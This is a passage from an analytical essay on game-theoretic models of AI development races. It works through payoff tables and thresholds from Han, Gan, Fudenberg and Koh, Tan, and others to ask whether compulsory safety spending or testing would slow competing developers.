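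So far, the developers have gained speed by spending money. They can also gain it by skipping precautions, and *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models that choice. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested people in the same race, and *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) tested language models in it.

Two developers race to complete *W* steps. The first to finish wins a prize *B*, and they share it if they tie. A safe developer completes one step per round and pays a safety cost *c* per round. An unsafe developer completes *s* steps per round, where *s* is greater than 1, and pays no safety cost. Each round also brings in earnings *b*, which the two divide in proportion to their speed. A developer that has been unsafe throughout suffers a disaster with probability *p* and loses everything it has made.

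In one of the paper's examples, the prize is 10,000, the race takes 100 steps, *b* is 4 and *c* is 1. The prize is therefore worth 100 for each round of a safe race, compared with 4 in ordinary earnings. Han and colleagues call this the early regime, in which the prize is close enough to be worth much more than what developers earn along the way. If we ignore the small sums and set *s* = 1.5 and *p* = 0.6, the developer in each row receives the following payoffs per round.

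| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer is safe** | 50 | 0 |
| **Developer is unsafe** | 60 | 30 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma like the one in hockey, and both developers end up with 30 when they could have had 50.

Two thresholds for *p* show when this kind of conflict arises:

1. Two safe developers finish together after *W* rounds, and each gets half the prize. That is *B*/(2*W*) per round.
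2. Two unsafe developers finish in *W*/*s* rounds, so half the prize is worth *sB*/(2*W*) per round. Each keeps it with probability 1 − *p*.
3. Both therefore do better by being safe if 1 is greater than (1 − *p*)*s*, which means that *p* is greater than 1 − 1/*s*.
4. When a safe developer meets an unsafe one, the unsafe one takes the whole prize. It averages (1 − *p*)*sB*/*W*, and the safe one gets no part of the prize.
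5. Developers in the model tend to copy whichever behavior has been earning more. Safety prevails if it earns more on average against an even mix of safe and unsafe rivals. This requires *B*/(2*W*) + 0 to be greater than (1 − *p*)(*sB*/*W* + *sB*/(2*W*)), which simplifies to *p* greater than 1 − 1/(3*s*).

With *s* = 1.5, safety is better for both developers once the risk of disaster exceeds 0.33, but it prevails only once the risk exceeds 0.78. Han and colleagues call the range between these thresholds the dilemma zone. Adding developers doesn't change the lower threshold, but it raises the upper one, to 0.94 with five developers, because a larger field is more likely to include at least one unsafe developer, who then wins the race.

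Neither formula includes the safety cost *c*. A careful developer loses 1 per round by paying for safety and an average of 50 by letting a rival finish first, so refunding its safety costs would hardly affect its decision.

The speed advantage matters far more, but its size matters less than one might expect. In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (2020), Han and colleagues return to the model and note that a developer that ignores safety always takes the big prize from a safe rival, whether it is 50 percent faster or 1 percent faster. With a 1 percent advantage (*s* = 1.01), skipping precautions saves almost no time, and two developers are better off both being safe whenever the risk of disaster exceeds 0.01. But safety prevails only when the risk exceeds 0.67. The dilemma zone between these two thresholds has a width of 2/(3*s*), so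 it is widest when the speed advantage is smallest.

A safety floor that removes only part of the advantage may therefore achieve little. If it reduces *s* from 1.5 to 1.1, the dilemma zone shifts from 0.33–0.78 to 0.09–0.70, and a race with a disaster risk of 0.6 stays unsafe. If the floor removes the advantage entirely, both developers finish together and share the prize, so neither gains from being unsafe. Like the helmet rule, this works because these developers have no other way to go faster.

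The thresholds also depend on the model's use of payoffs per round, which makes a prize that arrives in two-thirds of the time worth one and a half times as much. This suits developers that can move straight on to another race. If there were only one prize and delay did not reduce its value, two developers would be better off being safe at any risk above zero, but safety would prevail only at risks above 0.67, whatever the speed advantage. The dilemma would then cover a wider range of risks, and *c* would still not appear in either threshold.

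### When the prize is distant

If the race takes a million steps instead of 100, the same prize is worth only 0.01 per round. Developers then care mostly about ordinary earnings, and a safety cost of 1 is a large part of the 2 that each receives from an evenly divided market. Two safe developers earn *b*/2 − *c* each, while two unsafe ones earn (1 − *p*)*b*/2. Both do better with safety if *p* is greater than 2*c*/*b*, which is 0.5 with these numbers. This threshold now depends on the safety cost and no longer on the speed advantage.

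Equal costs can now make a great difference. Suppose a rule makes every developer pay *c*, but an unsafe developer can pay and still skip the precautions that would slow it down, for instance by commissioning the required audit and ignoring the findings. Both developers then pay the same amount, but the unsafe one is still faster. The table shows how high the risk of disaster has to be for safety to prevail over consistently unsafe behavior when *s* = 1.5 and the unsafe developer has no chance of being detected.

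| Steps to the prize | Prize per round | Risk needed when only safe developers pay | Risk needed when everyone pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.68 | 0.38 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.18 |

Equalizing the cost moves the threshold by about 0.01 when the prize is near and by about 0.45 when it is distant. The argument that equal safety costs reduce the incentive to race is therefore much stronger for developers that compete over this year's sales than for developers that expect a decisive breakthrough soon. How well it applies to AI depends on the size of the reward for being first.

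Retaliation also becomes useful when the prize is distant. Han and colleagues include conditionally safe developers, which start out safe and then copy their rival's previous move. With a near prize, copying doesn't help, because an unsafe rival's lead from the first round is enough to win everything. With a distant prize, an unsafe rival gains very little from that lead and then faces an equally fast competitor. In the paper's formula, conditional safety prevails once the risk exceeds *c*/*b*, or 0.25. This threshold is somewhat low, because the formula leaves out the risks the copying developer takes after it stops being safe. If it ran the same risk as its rival, the threshold would be 0.5.

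### Rules that are too broad

Han and colleagues warn that "blindly imposing regulations may not have the anticipated effect." When the prize is near, they recommend restraining unsafe developers only in the dilemma zone. Developers above that zone already choose safety, and forcing those below it to be safe would reduce their average payoff, because the time saved is worth more to them than the risk.

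They think regulators can also go too far when the prize is distant. Their model includes a chance that an unsafe developer is caught in any round and loses that round's earnings, which they describe as a simple form of regulation. If that chance is 50 percent, safety prevails in the distant-prize example at every level of risk, although developers would earn more by skipping precautions whenever the risk is below 0.33. With a near prize, the same penalty has almost no effect, because a developer who is caught loses only a few units of earnings and can still win the prize.

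The 2020 paper tests measures that change developers' speed. A safe developer can slow down an unsafe rival, for example by reporting it to the authorities, but loses some speed of its own. If the penalty is strong enough to halt both developers, safety prevails throughout the dilemma zone. A penalty that greatly slows the rival but barely slows the safe developer can also suppress risk-taking where the danger is low. Rewards that speed up safe developers don't have that drawback, so Han and colleagues prefer them when nobody yet knows how dangerous a technology is. They favor strong penalties when the risk is clearly high, as with new aircraft and medical products.

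Han and colleagues base these warnings on a narrow measure of social welfare, the developers' average payoff, which leaves out people outside the race. In the basic model, a disaster destroys only the unsafe developer's own gains. The researchers also try a version in which safe rivals suffer, but with a near prize the thresholds don't change, since a safe developer that has lost the race has little left to lose. With *s* = 1.5, skipping precautions therefore counts as better for society even when the chance of disaster is 30 percent. If outsiders lost as much in each disaster as the developer did, the chance of disaster above which safety is better for society would fall from 0.33 to 0.17, and larger outside losses would lower it further. The case against broad rules is reasonable for products whose failure mainly ruins the company that made them, but weak when failure could be a catastrophe.

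The need for rules may also depend on who competes with whom. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) ran the same race on networks in which a few developers have many competitors and most have only a few. Unsafe behavior became much less common than when everyone competed with everyone, and they suggest that regulators could influence the whole field by focusing on a few well-connected developers. Networks that gave every developer the same number of competitors made almost no difference. The few companies at the frontier of AI all compete with one another, so they resemble the fully connected case, where the dilemma is worst.

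## Does compulsory spending on safety slow the race?

A law could require every developer to devote a minimum share of its computing power, say a quarter, to making models safer. Chips are scarce, so those used for safety might be taken from capability research, which would slow the race, or from serving customers. Gan's model treats safety effort as fixed, so we can test this directly by raising the safety share for every developer and calculating the research share they settle on.

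### Three developers and a shared danger

Gan considers three AI developers. At full speed, each puts 50 percent of its computing power into capability research, 5 percent into safety research and 45 percent into serving customers. At this speed, they take 18 months to get from AI that can do all their programming to AI that beats top human experts at virtually every mental task.

Putting four times as much computing power into research only doubles the pace. The supply of chips also doubles every six months whatever the developers do, so a slower developer has more chips when it reaches each later stage. A developer that cuts research from 50 to 25 percent of its computing power therefore finishes in 22.1 months, only about four months later than it otherwise would.

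The hazard, which is the monthly chance of a catastrophe, comes partly from each step up to a stronger model and partly from use, for as long as a powerful model is running. Safety knowledge reduces both parts. A year of safety research at the 5 percent share cuts all later hazard by about 64 percent. Half of that learning needs no dedicated computing power, and the other half grows with the square root of the safety share, so raising the share from 5 to 25 percent speeds up learning by 62 percent. Slowing down gives the developer more time to learn before each new level of capability, but it also means spending longer at each level. With Gan's numbers, the extra knowledge lowers the risk by more than the longer exposure raises it.

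If no catastrophe occurs, each of the three developers has a business worth *B*, and one of them also wins a prize worth 3*B*. Finishing earlier improves a developer's odds of winning the prize, and one that finishes a year ahead of two rivals who are tied wins it 55 percent of the time. A catastrophe caused by any developer destroys all three businesses and the prize.

### When a developer will wait another month

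Suppose the three are level, each with a one-in-three chance of the prize, and one of them considers finishing a month later.

1. Everything it hopes to gain arrives a month later. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, this lowers the value by 0.25 percent, which is *r*, the monthly discount rate.
2. Its rivals gain a month's head start. Each month multiplies a rival's odds against it by e^*κ*, where *κ* (kappa) measures how strongly the prize depends on arriving early. At *κ* = 0.075, its chance of winning falls from 33.3 to about 31.7 percent, a loss of roughly one-twentieth. The prize makes up half of everything at stake in the industry (*π* = 0.5), so the developer loses about 2.5 percent of its expected payoff. In symbols, with *N* developers, that is *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*/*N*.
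3. Waiting therefore costs it 2.75 percent of its expected payoff.
4. Let *V* be the amount of hazard that a month's wait would remove if all three developers waited. One that waits alone makes only its own work safer, and its work carries a third of the danger, so it removes *V*/3. Removing 1 percent of hazard raises its expected payoff by about 1 percent, because a catastrophe would leave it with nothing.
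5. It waits only if *V*/3 is at least 2.75 percent.

Multiplying by *N* gives Gan's condition for accepting one more month of delay:

*V* ≥ *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π* = 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month.

A common speed rule, which limits the pace of capability research for every developer, changes the condition greatly. All three developers then wait together, so nobody's odds change and the whole of *V* counts. The only remaining loss from waiting is *r*, so another month is worthwhile if it removes at least 0.25 percent of hazard, whereas a racing developer would require 33 times as much.

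Part of the difference comes from the hazard externality, the danger to others that a developer adds but does not take into account. This raises the threshold from 0.25 to 0.75 percent. The prize adds the remaining 7.5 percentage points.

The expression *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π* includes neither the required safety share nor the cost of safety. A safety floor can change only *V*, and at racing speeds more safety knowledge lowers *V* because less danger remains for an extra month to remove. At 50 percent research, another month of waiting is then worth less than 8.3 percent, so each developer speeds up until it is worth 8.3 percent again.

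### Five times as much safety work

Gan raises the share that all three developers spend on safety and leaves the prize and the technology's dangers unchanged. The table's figures for the customers' share, the finishing times and the risks with research held at 50 percent come from the same equations.

| Required safety share | Research share in the race | Left for customers | Months to finish | Risk in the race | Risk if research stayed at 50% | Risk under a common speed rule |
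|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50.0% | 45.0% | 18.0 | 75.0% | 75.0% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 58.9% | 31.1% | 17.1 | 67.5% | 65.0% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75.0% | 0% | 15.8 | 53.6% | 45.9% | 4.1% |

The developers finish about two months sooner when they devote five times as much of their computing power to safety. They move chips that were serving customers to safety work, and then move more of those chips to research.

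The floor still lowers the risk of catastrophe by 21 percentage points, raising the chance of avoiding one from 25 to 46 percent. Faster racing cancels about a quarter of the benefit of the extra safety work, since the risk of catastrophe would have fallen to 45.9 percent if research had stayed at its previous level. The equalization argument is therefore wrong about speed here, but there is still a case for requiring safety work.

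The 4.1 percent in the last column is a demanding standard because Gan's common speed rule, which maximizes the developers' joint payoff, is very slow. At the 5 percent safety share, it leaves 0.06 percent of computing power for capability research and delays the finish from 18 months to 69. If the rule may delay the finish by no more than 12 months, the risk is 47 percent, not far below the risk under the 25 percent safety floor with no speed rule.

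### Which chips give way

In the last row of the table, the developers stop serving customers, which no real company would do. This happens because Gan counts only what developers stand to gain at the end, not the revenue they earn before then, so they lose nothing by taking chips from customers. Gan notes that, for the same reason, a developer allowed to choose its own safety share would move chips from customers to safety even without a law. The model therefore contains almost no cost of safety for a floor to equalize. It can show what happens to speed once everyone does more safety work, but not whether competition had made them do too little.

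A safety floor could slow the race by using up computing power if the model also put a value on customers. If each developer had to keep 45 percent of its computing power for customers, a 25 percent safety floor would leave at most 30 percent for capability research. In Gan's equations, the race would then take 21 months and carry a risk of about 36 percent.

Some evidence indicates what a real developer would protect if it had to spend more on safety. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) draws on the registration statement that Anthropic filed in October 2026 before selling shares to the public. Anthropic describes itself as "first and foremost a research lab" and reports that demand for its computing power has historically exceeded supply. At least 73 percent of its spending on computing in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers.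 Gan infers that the company sells less than customers would buy so that it can keep chips for research. If so, it would probably meet a safety requirement by cutting service to customers before research, as in the racing model, though surely not until it had no customers left.

The inputs to Gan's model come mainly from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of tentative proposals for regulating American developers. One proposal addresses this problem by requiring companies to spend 25 percent of their computing power on safety research and 70 percent on serving outside customers. Together, the two minimums would cap capability research at the remaining 5 percent. *How to pace the US frontier* adds that a safety minimum would be enough by itself if it were set high enough. In Gan's model, it would have to exceed 50 percent to push capability research below its starting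 level.

Safety work can also speed up the race directly, because some of its discoveries make models more capable. The AI Futures Project assumes that a 25 percent safety allocation would advance capabilities as much as another 5 percent of computing power spent on capability research. It would require companies to publish the results and most of the code from the required safety work, so that their rivals would also get any capability gains. This is meant to discourage companies from passing off capability research as safety work. Gan's racing model omits this spillover, so it may understate how much a spending floor accelerates research.

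The timing of safety work also matters. In the paper on allocating computing power, Gan considers a single developer whose division of computing power is set by a regulator. If research stays at 50 percent and safety at 14.8 percent, the risk falls from 75 to 57.7 percent, and customers lose about 11.5 percent of the services they would have had during the 18 months. For the same loss to customers, the risk can fall to 51.0 percent if safety starts with more than a third of the computing power and drops back to 5 percent by the halfway point in capability, because knowledge gained early protects everything that comes later. A floor that starts high may therefore do more good than a flat one, although this developer has no rivals.

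### Better safety research

A rule might also make each hour of safety work more productive, for example if auditors pushed developers toward methods that work. Gan tests this by making safety research more productive while leaving its share at 5 percent.

| Productivity of safety research | Risk if research stayed at 50% | Research share in the race | Risk in the race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 75.0% | 50.0% | 75.0% |
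| 1.25 times | 63.0% | 61.3% | 66.1% |
| 1.5 times | 51.1% | 78.1% | 59.1% |
| 2 times | 31.6% | 95.0% | 44.0% |

Faster racing gives back between 26 and 34 percent of the improvement. Most of the benefit survives again, and again the race speeds up.

Competition accounts for only part of this acceleration. Under a common speed rule, the developers also go faster when safety research improves. At 1.25 times the baseline productivity, their research share rises from 0.06 to 0.22 percent, while the risk falls from 5.8 to 4.9 percent. Delay provides less protection when the technology is safer, so even an industry that acted as one would wait less.

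Reducing the productivity of safety research to three-quarters of the baseline doesn't slow the race either. Racing developers then put 95 percent of their computing power into capability research, and the risk rises to 89 percent. At any speed, they now learn too little from a month's wait for it to be worth 8.3 percent, so they stop only when they run out of chips.

### How much depends on the inputs

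The AI Futures Project gave its figures of 18 months, a 75 percent risk and three companies "for the sake of example." It also guessed that the risk could fall to about 40 percent if outside assessors estimated the danger at each company and the government capped that danger. Gan treats the 40 percent figure as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start, and uses it to set the productivity of safety research. The 21-point reduction from the safety floor therefore depends on a guess about a different policy.

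The assumed safety share is easier to compare with practice. Anthropic estimated that safety work used 6 percent of its computing power for AI research and development from July 13 to 20, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). That is somewhat lower than in Gan's baseline, where safety gets 5 of the 55 points that go to research of either kind, or about 9 percent. The estimate is weak evidence because it covers only one week at one company. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic also says it would expect such figures to shift if developers coordinated on slowing down.

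Nobody has measured *κ*, which sets how the prize depends on speed. Gan picks the value at which racing developers choose 50 percent research, so the speed of the race is an assumption of the model. That speed is also very sensitive to *κ*. Halving *κ* cuts research to 8 percent and risk to 49 percent, a larger improvement than five times as much safety work produces.

The share of the danger attributed to the contest for the prize also depends on whether that contest is removed before or after developers start to count all the danger they add. The risk is 75 percent under racing and 5.8 percent under the common speed rule, a gap of about 69 points. If speed no longer affects who wins the prize, the threshold for waiting drops from 8.3 to 0.75 percent and the risk to 11.8 percent, which closes 91 percent of the gap. If each developer first starts to count all the danger it adds, the threshold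 drops to 2.75 percent and the risk to 33 percent, and removing the contest afterwards closes only the remaining 39 percent of the gap. The order matters because the effects multiply. A developer that ignores two-thirds of the danger it adds demands three times as much hazard reduction for everything it gives up by waiting, including its chance of the prize.

The prize matters even less when the technology is less dangerous. When Gan refits the model to a full-speed risk of 25 percent, the contest accounts for 69 percent of the gap if it is removed first and 20 percent if it is removed second. The fitted *κ* is also much smaller, so a year's lead would multiply a developer's odds against a rival by only about 1.12, compared with 2.5 in the baseline.

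When the risk at full speed is below about 12 percent, developers in the model race even without a contest. At 10 percent, an extra month at the 50 percent research share removes 0.63 percent of hazard. Given impatience and the hazard externality alone, the month would have to remove 0.75 percent to be worthwhile to a developer, so developers would go faster even if speed had no effect on the prize. Surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5 to 10 percent, although Gan argues that the risk in a full-speed race should be higher than these general estimates.

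These checks weaken the claim that the prize drives the race, but they weaken the conclusion about safety floors less. None of the three possible drivers (the prize, impatience and the hazard externality) depends on the required safety share, so the floor doesn't change the threshold, whatever mix of them is at work.

The model's fixed strategies are a more serious limitation. Each developer picks one research share and keeps it for the whole period, so it can't respond to its rivals, unlike the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model. The three developers also start level, so unlike the stronger teams in the 2013 model, none has a lead it can trade for safety. Gan's result therefore applies best to a close race among similar companies.

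### The White House accord

Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, a voluntary agreement under which six AI and chip companies are to monitor their models and have their safety controls audited. Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race, because each company remains free to choose its research share and so still requires a hazard cut of about 8.3 percent to wait another month.

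The conclusion about speed follows almost directly from the way Gan sets up the model. The threshold depends only on the prize, the hazard externality and impatience, so an agreement that leaves the prize, the hazard externality and the choice of research share unchanged can't move it. Anyone who thinks audits would change one of these factors, for instance by holding a company responsible for harm to outsiders, has reason to doubt the conclusion.

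On risk, Gan is less dismissive, since audits could lead companies to do more safety work or to do it better. The 25 percent safety share, which lowers risk from 75 to 53.6 percent, is a rough guide to how much audits might achieve, though the accord doesn't require companies to devote any set amount of computing power to safety. On the other hand, the model doesn't represent monitoring, so it can't capture the benefit of an auditor finding a dangerous fault in time. The accord mentions the possibility of making audits compulsory by law, which would stop companies from skipping them to save money. Each company could still put as many of its remaining chips as it liked into capability research.

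## Would developers race if safety cost them nothing?

A safety floor can at best equalize developers' safety costs. One way to test the equalization argument is to go further and suppose that safety is free. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh model roughly this case and find that two developers may still race. In their model, safety research advances by itself, development has no direct cost, and a careful developer gives up only speed.

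### Racing and pacing

Each developer sees its rival's progress and keeps choosing a speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (its maximum). A safety threshold, representing the state of alignment research or the readiness of institutions, rises at a constant rate *g* between 0 and 1. The risk of disaster begins when the more capable developer passes the threshold, and it can grow as that developer moves further past it. A disaster would permanently end both developers' profits.

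Full-speed research raises a developer's own profit at a rate *α* and lowers its rival's at a rate *β*. Since *α* is larger than *β*, both earn more when they advance together.

Racing means going at full speed whatever happens. Under pacing, two developers that are level at the safety threshold advance at *g*, the same rate as safety. If they are slightly above the threshold, they pause until safety catches up. A developer that has fallen behind goes at full speed until it draws level, and in the meantime the leader does whatever benefits it most, which may mean waiting.

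The paper's main example is easier to follow if one unit of its time is ten years. Then *α* is 20 percent a year, *β* is 10 percent a year, safety advances at half speed, and developers discount future profits at 30 percent a year. The hazard grows during a race, so Fudenberg and Koh summarize it as an effective hazard, the constant hazard rate that would make a race starting at the safety threshold worth the same to a developer. The effective hazard in this example is 9 percent a year. Payoffs below are in years of current profit.

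1. If both race, profits grow by *α* − *β* = 10 percent a year until disaster strikes. Racing is worth 1/(0.30 − 0.10 + 0.09) = 3.45.
2. If both pace, profits grow by only 5 percent a year, but there is no hazard. Pacing is worth 1/(0.30 − 0.05) = 4.00.
3. Pacing together is therefore at least as good as racing together if the effective hazard is at least (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), which is 5 percent.
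4. Now suppose a leader paces while a rival far behind it keeps racing. The leader's own progress adds 10 percent a year to its profit and the rival's takes 10 percent away, so pacing is worth 1/0.30 = 3.33. The leader does better by racing if the effective hazard is below (1 − *g*)*α*, which is 10 percent.

Slowing down alone costs a developer more than slowing down together with its rival, because a racing rival takes 10 percent a year from its profit growth and a pacing rival takes only 5 percent. The two cutoffs therefore differ by (1 − *g*)*β* and divide the possible hazards into three regions.

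| Effective hazard per year | Both race | Both pace | Leader paces, distant rival races | Which plans are equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 4.35 | 4.00 | 3.33 | Racing only |
| 9% | 3.45 | 4.00 | 3.33 | Racing and pacing |
| 12% | 3.13 | 4.00 | 3.33 | Pacing only |

At 3 percent, each developer is better off when both race than when both pace, even after counting its own possible ruin. No threat of retaliation can keep them pacing forever, because either one can secure at least the racing payoff by going at full speed. Outsiders lose from the race, but their losses don't reduce the developers' profits.

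At 9 percent, both developers would prefer to pace, but pacing and racing can each be stable. Suppose the leader is exactly at the safety threshold and its rival is one year of full-speed research behind. If the leader slows to half speed, the rival catches up in two years. If the rival then paces too, the leader gets 3.70, compared with 3.45 for racing from the start. If the rival keeps racing, the leader gets only 3.40, because it has given up its lead in exchange for two safe years. Whether the leader slows therefore depends on what it expects the rival to do after catching up. In January 2026, Hassabis and Amodei said they would accept a pause if everyone paused, a preference that fits this region.

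At 12 percent, a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does, so racing at all times is no longer an equilibrium. This result is weaker than it sounds because it depends on the model's requirement that an equilibrium make sense from every starting position, including those with one developer ahead. If two developers start level and each is convinced that the other will race regardless, neither gains by slowing down, because its rival would create the same danger anyway.

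### When safety lags, and when it nearly keeps up

Even developers willing to pace will do so only if safety is not too far behind. Suppose the hazard jumps to 9 percent a year once the leading model passes the threshold, and stays there. By the paper's formulas, two developers who are level with each other will then pause if they are less than about seven months of full-speed research ahead of safety. With a seven-month lead, the pause lasts 15 months, during which their profits stop growing and the hazard continues. If they are further ahead, both prefer to race forever.

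Faster safety research helps, but developers may still race even when safety advances almost as fast as capability can.

This is because the danger of racing and the reward for it shrink together. Suppose each year of research beyond the threshold adds 3 percentage points to the yearly hazard. When safety moves at 99 percent of full speed, it falls behind a race by only a hundredth of a year each year, and the effective hazard is about 0.15 percent. But a developer that slows to the pace of safety avoids very little danger and gives up very little growth. The cutoffs have also fallen, to 0.1 and 0.2 percent, and the hazard lies between them, so racing and pacing are both still equilibria. In this example, racing remains an equilibrium when safety moves at almost full speed, unless each year beyond the threshold adds more than 4 points.

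This result holds only if danger builds up gradually. If crossing the threshold instead brought a fixed hazard at once, the cutoffs would keep falling while the hazard stayed constant, so safety research that nearly kept up would rule out racing. Nobody knows whether a gradual or a fixed hazard better describes AI.

### Models that rivals cannot see

To study hidden leads, Fudenberg and Koh add a delay before deployment, during which rivals can't see a new model. A developer that secretly races for a year while its rival holds itself to half speed gains a lead of half a year's research. The rival may then start racing too, but the first developer keeps its lead and earns extra profits from it until a disaster occurs.

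If the hazard is below the lower cutoff, pacing can't be sustained, even without a delay. At or above the upper cutoff, pacing can survive any delay, because the extra hazard outweighs even a lead that the rival never discovers. Between the two cutoffs, pacing survives only if the rival discovers the lead soon enough. With the example's profits and a fixed hazard, the longest delay that pacing can survive is about five months at a hazard of 5.5 percent a year, two years at 7 percent and six years at 9 percent. If AI companies keep models to themselves for only a few months, secrecy would break an agreement to pace mainly when the hazard is just high enough to make pacing worthwhile.

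Fudenberg and Koh suggest that developers could gain by committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance to third-party evaluators working inside the company. A safety floor that required this would support restraint separately from any effect on equalizing costs.

Cheating also has to be discovered early enough for the leader to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) studies a pause in which the follower secretly continues development. The leader's window for responding is the time the follower needs to catch up minus the time the leader needs to restart. If catching up takes 12 months and restarting takes three, the window is nine months, so discovering the cheating in month ten is too late to protect the lead. A leader that is overtaken can still win the race, however. In the paper's main calibration, a follower that cheats throughout a 36-month pause overtakes the paused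 leader, but the leader still reaches the most advanced stage of AI in the model first, in month 39.6.

### Stopping for good

*Racing to Ruin*, the earlier of the two Fudenberg and Koh papers, is about when developers will stop advancing altogether. In its model, both developers advance at the same speed until they stop, and they can't start again. The danger comes only from advancing, so once both have stopped they can enjoy their profits safely.

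If each developer can immediately see when the other stops, competition has a limit. At some point, the hazard outweighs what a developer would gain by continuing, even if its rival stood still. A developer that stops there knows that its rival will see this and stop too, so neither goes further. Both stop out of self-interest, without a rule requiring it, although they may stop late.

A delay before a developer learns that its rival has stopped undermines this reasoning. With the same profits and discount rate as before, a constant hazard of 25 percent a year and an average delay of one year, racing forever is worth 2.22 years of current profit. Stopping first is worth 2.63 if the rival stops on hearing the news, so a developer that trusts its rival to do so should stop. If the news took more than two and a half years on average, stopping first would no longer pay, and both developers could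 go on racing until disaster struck.

Fudenberg and Koh then let each developer suspect that its rival is of a kind that never stops. Against such a rival, stopping first is worth only 1.54. If *p* is the chance that the rival would respond, stopping first beats racing when

2.63*p* + 1.54(1 − *p*) > 2.22,

or when *p* is above 63 percent. Below that, every equilibrium in this example ends in disaster, although two developers that both wanted to stop would each be better off if they did. The required trust varies greatly with the inputs. In the paper's own example, with a hazard four times as high and more patient developers, the figure for the same one-year delay is 11 percent.

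Learning sooner whether a rival has stopped can make it harder for developers to stop together. Two developers might stop on the same date, but each is tempted to continue until it confirms that the other has stopped, and quick confirmation strengthens that temptation. In the paper's example, with about an 8 percent chance that a rival is willing to stop, stopping together is possible when this confirmation takes three years but impossible when it takes one. It becomes possible again when the delay falls below about seven months, because stopping first is then worthwhile.

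### When waiting gives no protection

Tan (2026) makes a still bleaker argument in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, that the size of the disaster doesn't matter. The paper models two players, either of whom can deploy AGI first. Suppose AGI is worth 200 to the first to deploy it and nothing to the other. Deployment costs 10, the system has a 90 percent chance of being safe, and a catastrophe would cost each player 3,000.

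- A player that deploys first expects 0.9 × 200 − 0.1 × 3,000 − 10 = −130.
- A player that lets its rival deploy expects −0.1 × 3,000 = −300.

Deploying is better by 170, even though the player expects a loss from it. The 300 of expected damage appears on both lines and cancels out, so the advantage would still be 170 if the catastrophe were ten times as large. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions under which players deploy despite an expected loss. This region widens as the possible catastrophe gets worse.

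The cancellation depends on the strong assumption that somebody will deploy now in any case. Suppose a player thinks that if it holds back, there is only a 40 percent chance that its rival will deploy, and that otherwise nobody will. Its expected loss from waiting is then 0.4 × 300 = 120, which is less than 130, so it waits. Tan defends the assumption by saying the model describes a race already under way, in which the rival accelerates by default. That may be true of the last weeks before a decisive breakthrough, but it is less convincing for years of research in which developers can watch each other and respond.

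*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* also assumes that a catastrophe hurts both sides, but a country that pauses removes the danger from its own AI, while one that races accepts a 15 percent risk. If the countries consider a catastrophe bad enough, both pause out of self-interest. If they consider it less severe, a pause may depend on trust, or the leader may pause while the country behind it races to close the gap. When the two are nearly level and fear defeat more than catastrophe, both race.

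Equal safety costs do little to reduce the incentive to race in Tan's example. If the law doubled the cost of deployment from 10 to 20 for whoever deployed first, the advantage of going first would fall only from 170 to 160. If both players had to pay the extra 10 whether or not they deployed, the advantage would stay at 170, because a cost that both bear either way cancels out of the comparison, as the catastrophe does. Tan instead proposes a deposit that a developer would forfeit by deploying without an independent safety certificate. The deposit works because only the player that deploys can lose it.

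A safety floor can still remove one motive for racing, fear of a careless rival. If the rival's AGI had only an 80 percent chance of being safe, the loss from letting it deploy first would be 600 instead of 300, and the advantage of deploying first would rise from 170 to 470. Tan finds this reasoning in public statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. A floor that raised the rival's chance to 90 percent would remove the extra 300, but not the remaining 170, which comes from the prize.

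### What a floor adds to self-interest

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the effect of a floor depends on the kind of safety it provides. A floor that speeds up safety research favors pacing. In the main example, raising *g* from 0.5 to 0.7 lowers the hazard cutoffs from 5 and 10 percent a year to 3 and 6 percent. At a fixed hazard of 4 percent a year, developers that previously could only race could now pace.

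Precautions that make models less dangerous beyond the threshold have the opposite effect on speed. Suppose a floor cuts a fixed hazard from 9 to 4 percent a year and leaves *g* at 0.5. For developers that were already racing from the threshold, the chance of disaster within ten years falls from 59 to 33 percent. But for developers that were pacing, it rises from zero to 33 percent, because a 4 percent hazard no longer deters them from racing.

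When racing and pacing are both equilibria, having a reason to expect restraint from each other matters more to developers than having equal costs. An agreement on speed could provide that reason, and disclosing internal models would help developers keep to the agreement. A rule that specifies only how much safety work to do leaves each developer unsure how fast the others will go.

A safety floor could still be useful when the hazard is high enough to rule out permanent racing, because developers act on their own estimates of the hazard. A developer that estimates it at 3 percent when it is really 12 percent will race. Compulsory tests could correct this mistake if they measured the hazard well and rivals could see the results.

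## Does a compulsory test before release remove the advantage of being first?

Some safety rules affect both how much a developer must spend and when it may release a model. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed one in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026. Outside testers would examine the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. If a model did badly, the government could block or reverse its release. Amodei compares this to how the Federal Aviation Administration treats airplanes. He does not specify a minimum wait before release.

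Two developers that pay the same fee can still rush to release first. A compulsory test might do more than an equal fee to reduce racing, because it can prevent early release.

### Release now or test first

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two developers that have each built an AI system without knowing whether it is safe. Each can release its system in the first of two periods, or test it in the first and decide in the second whether to release it. Release shows for certain whether a system is safe, but a developer withdraws an unsafe one only after it has done its damage. A safe system always passes the test, but an unsafe one may pass too.

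A developer that releases a safe system first keeps more than half the market when its rival arrives. The dangers of the two systems are also correlated, because developers build their systems in similar ways and may repeat each other's mistakes.

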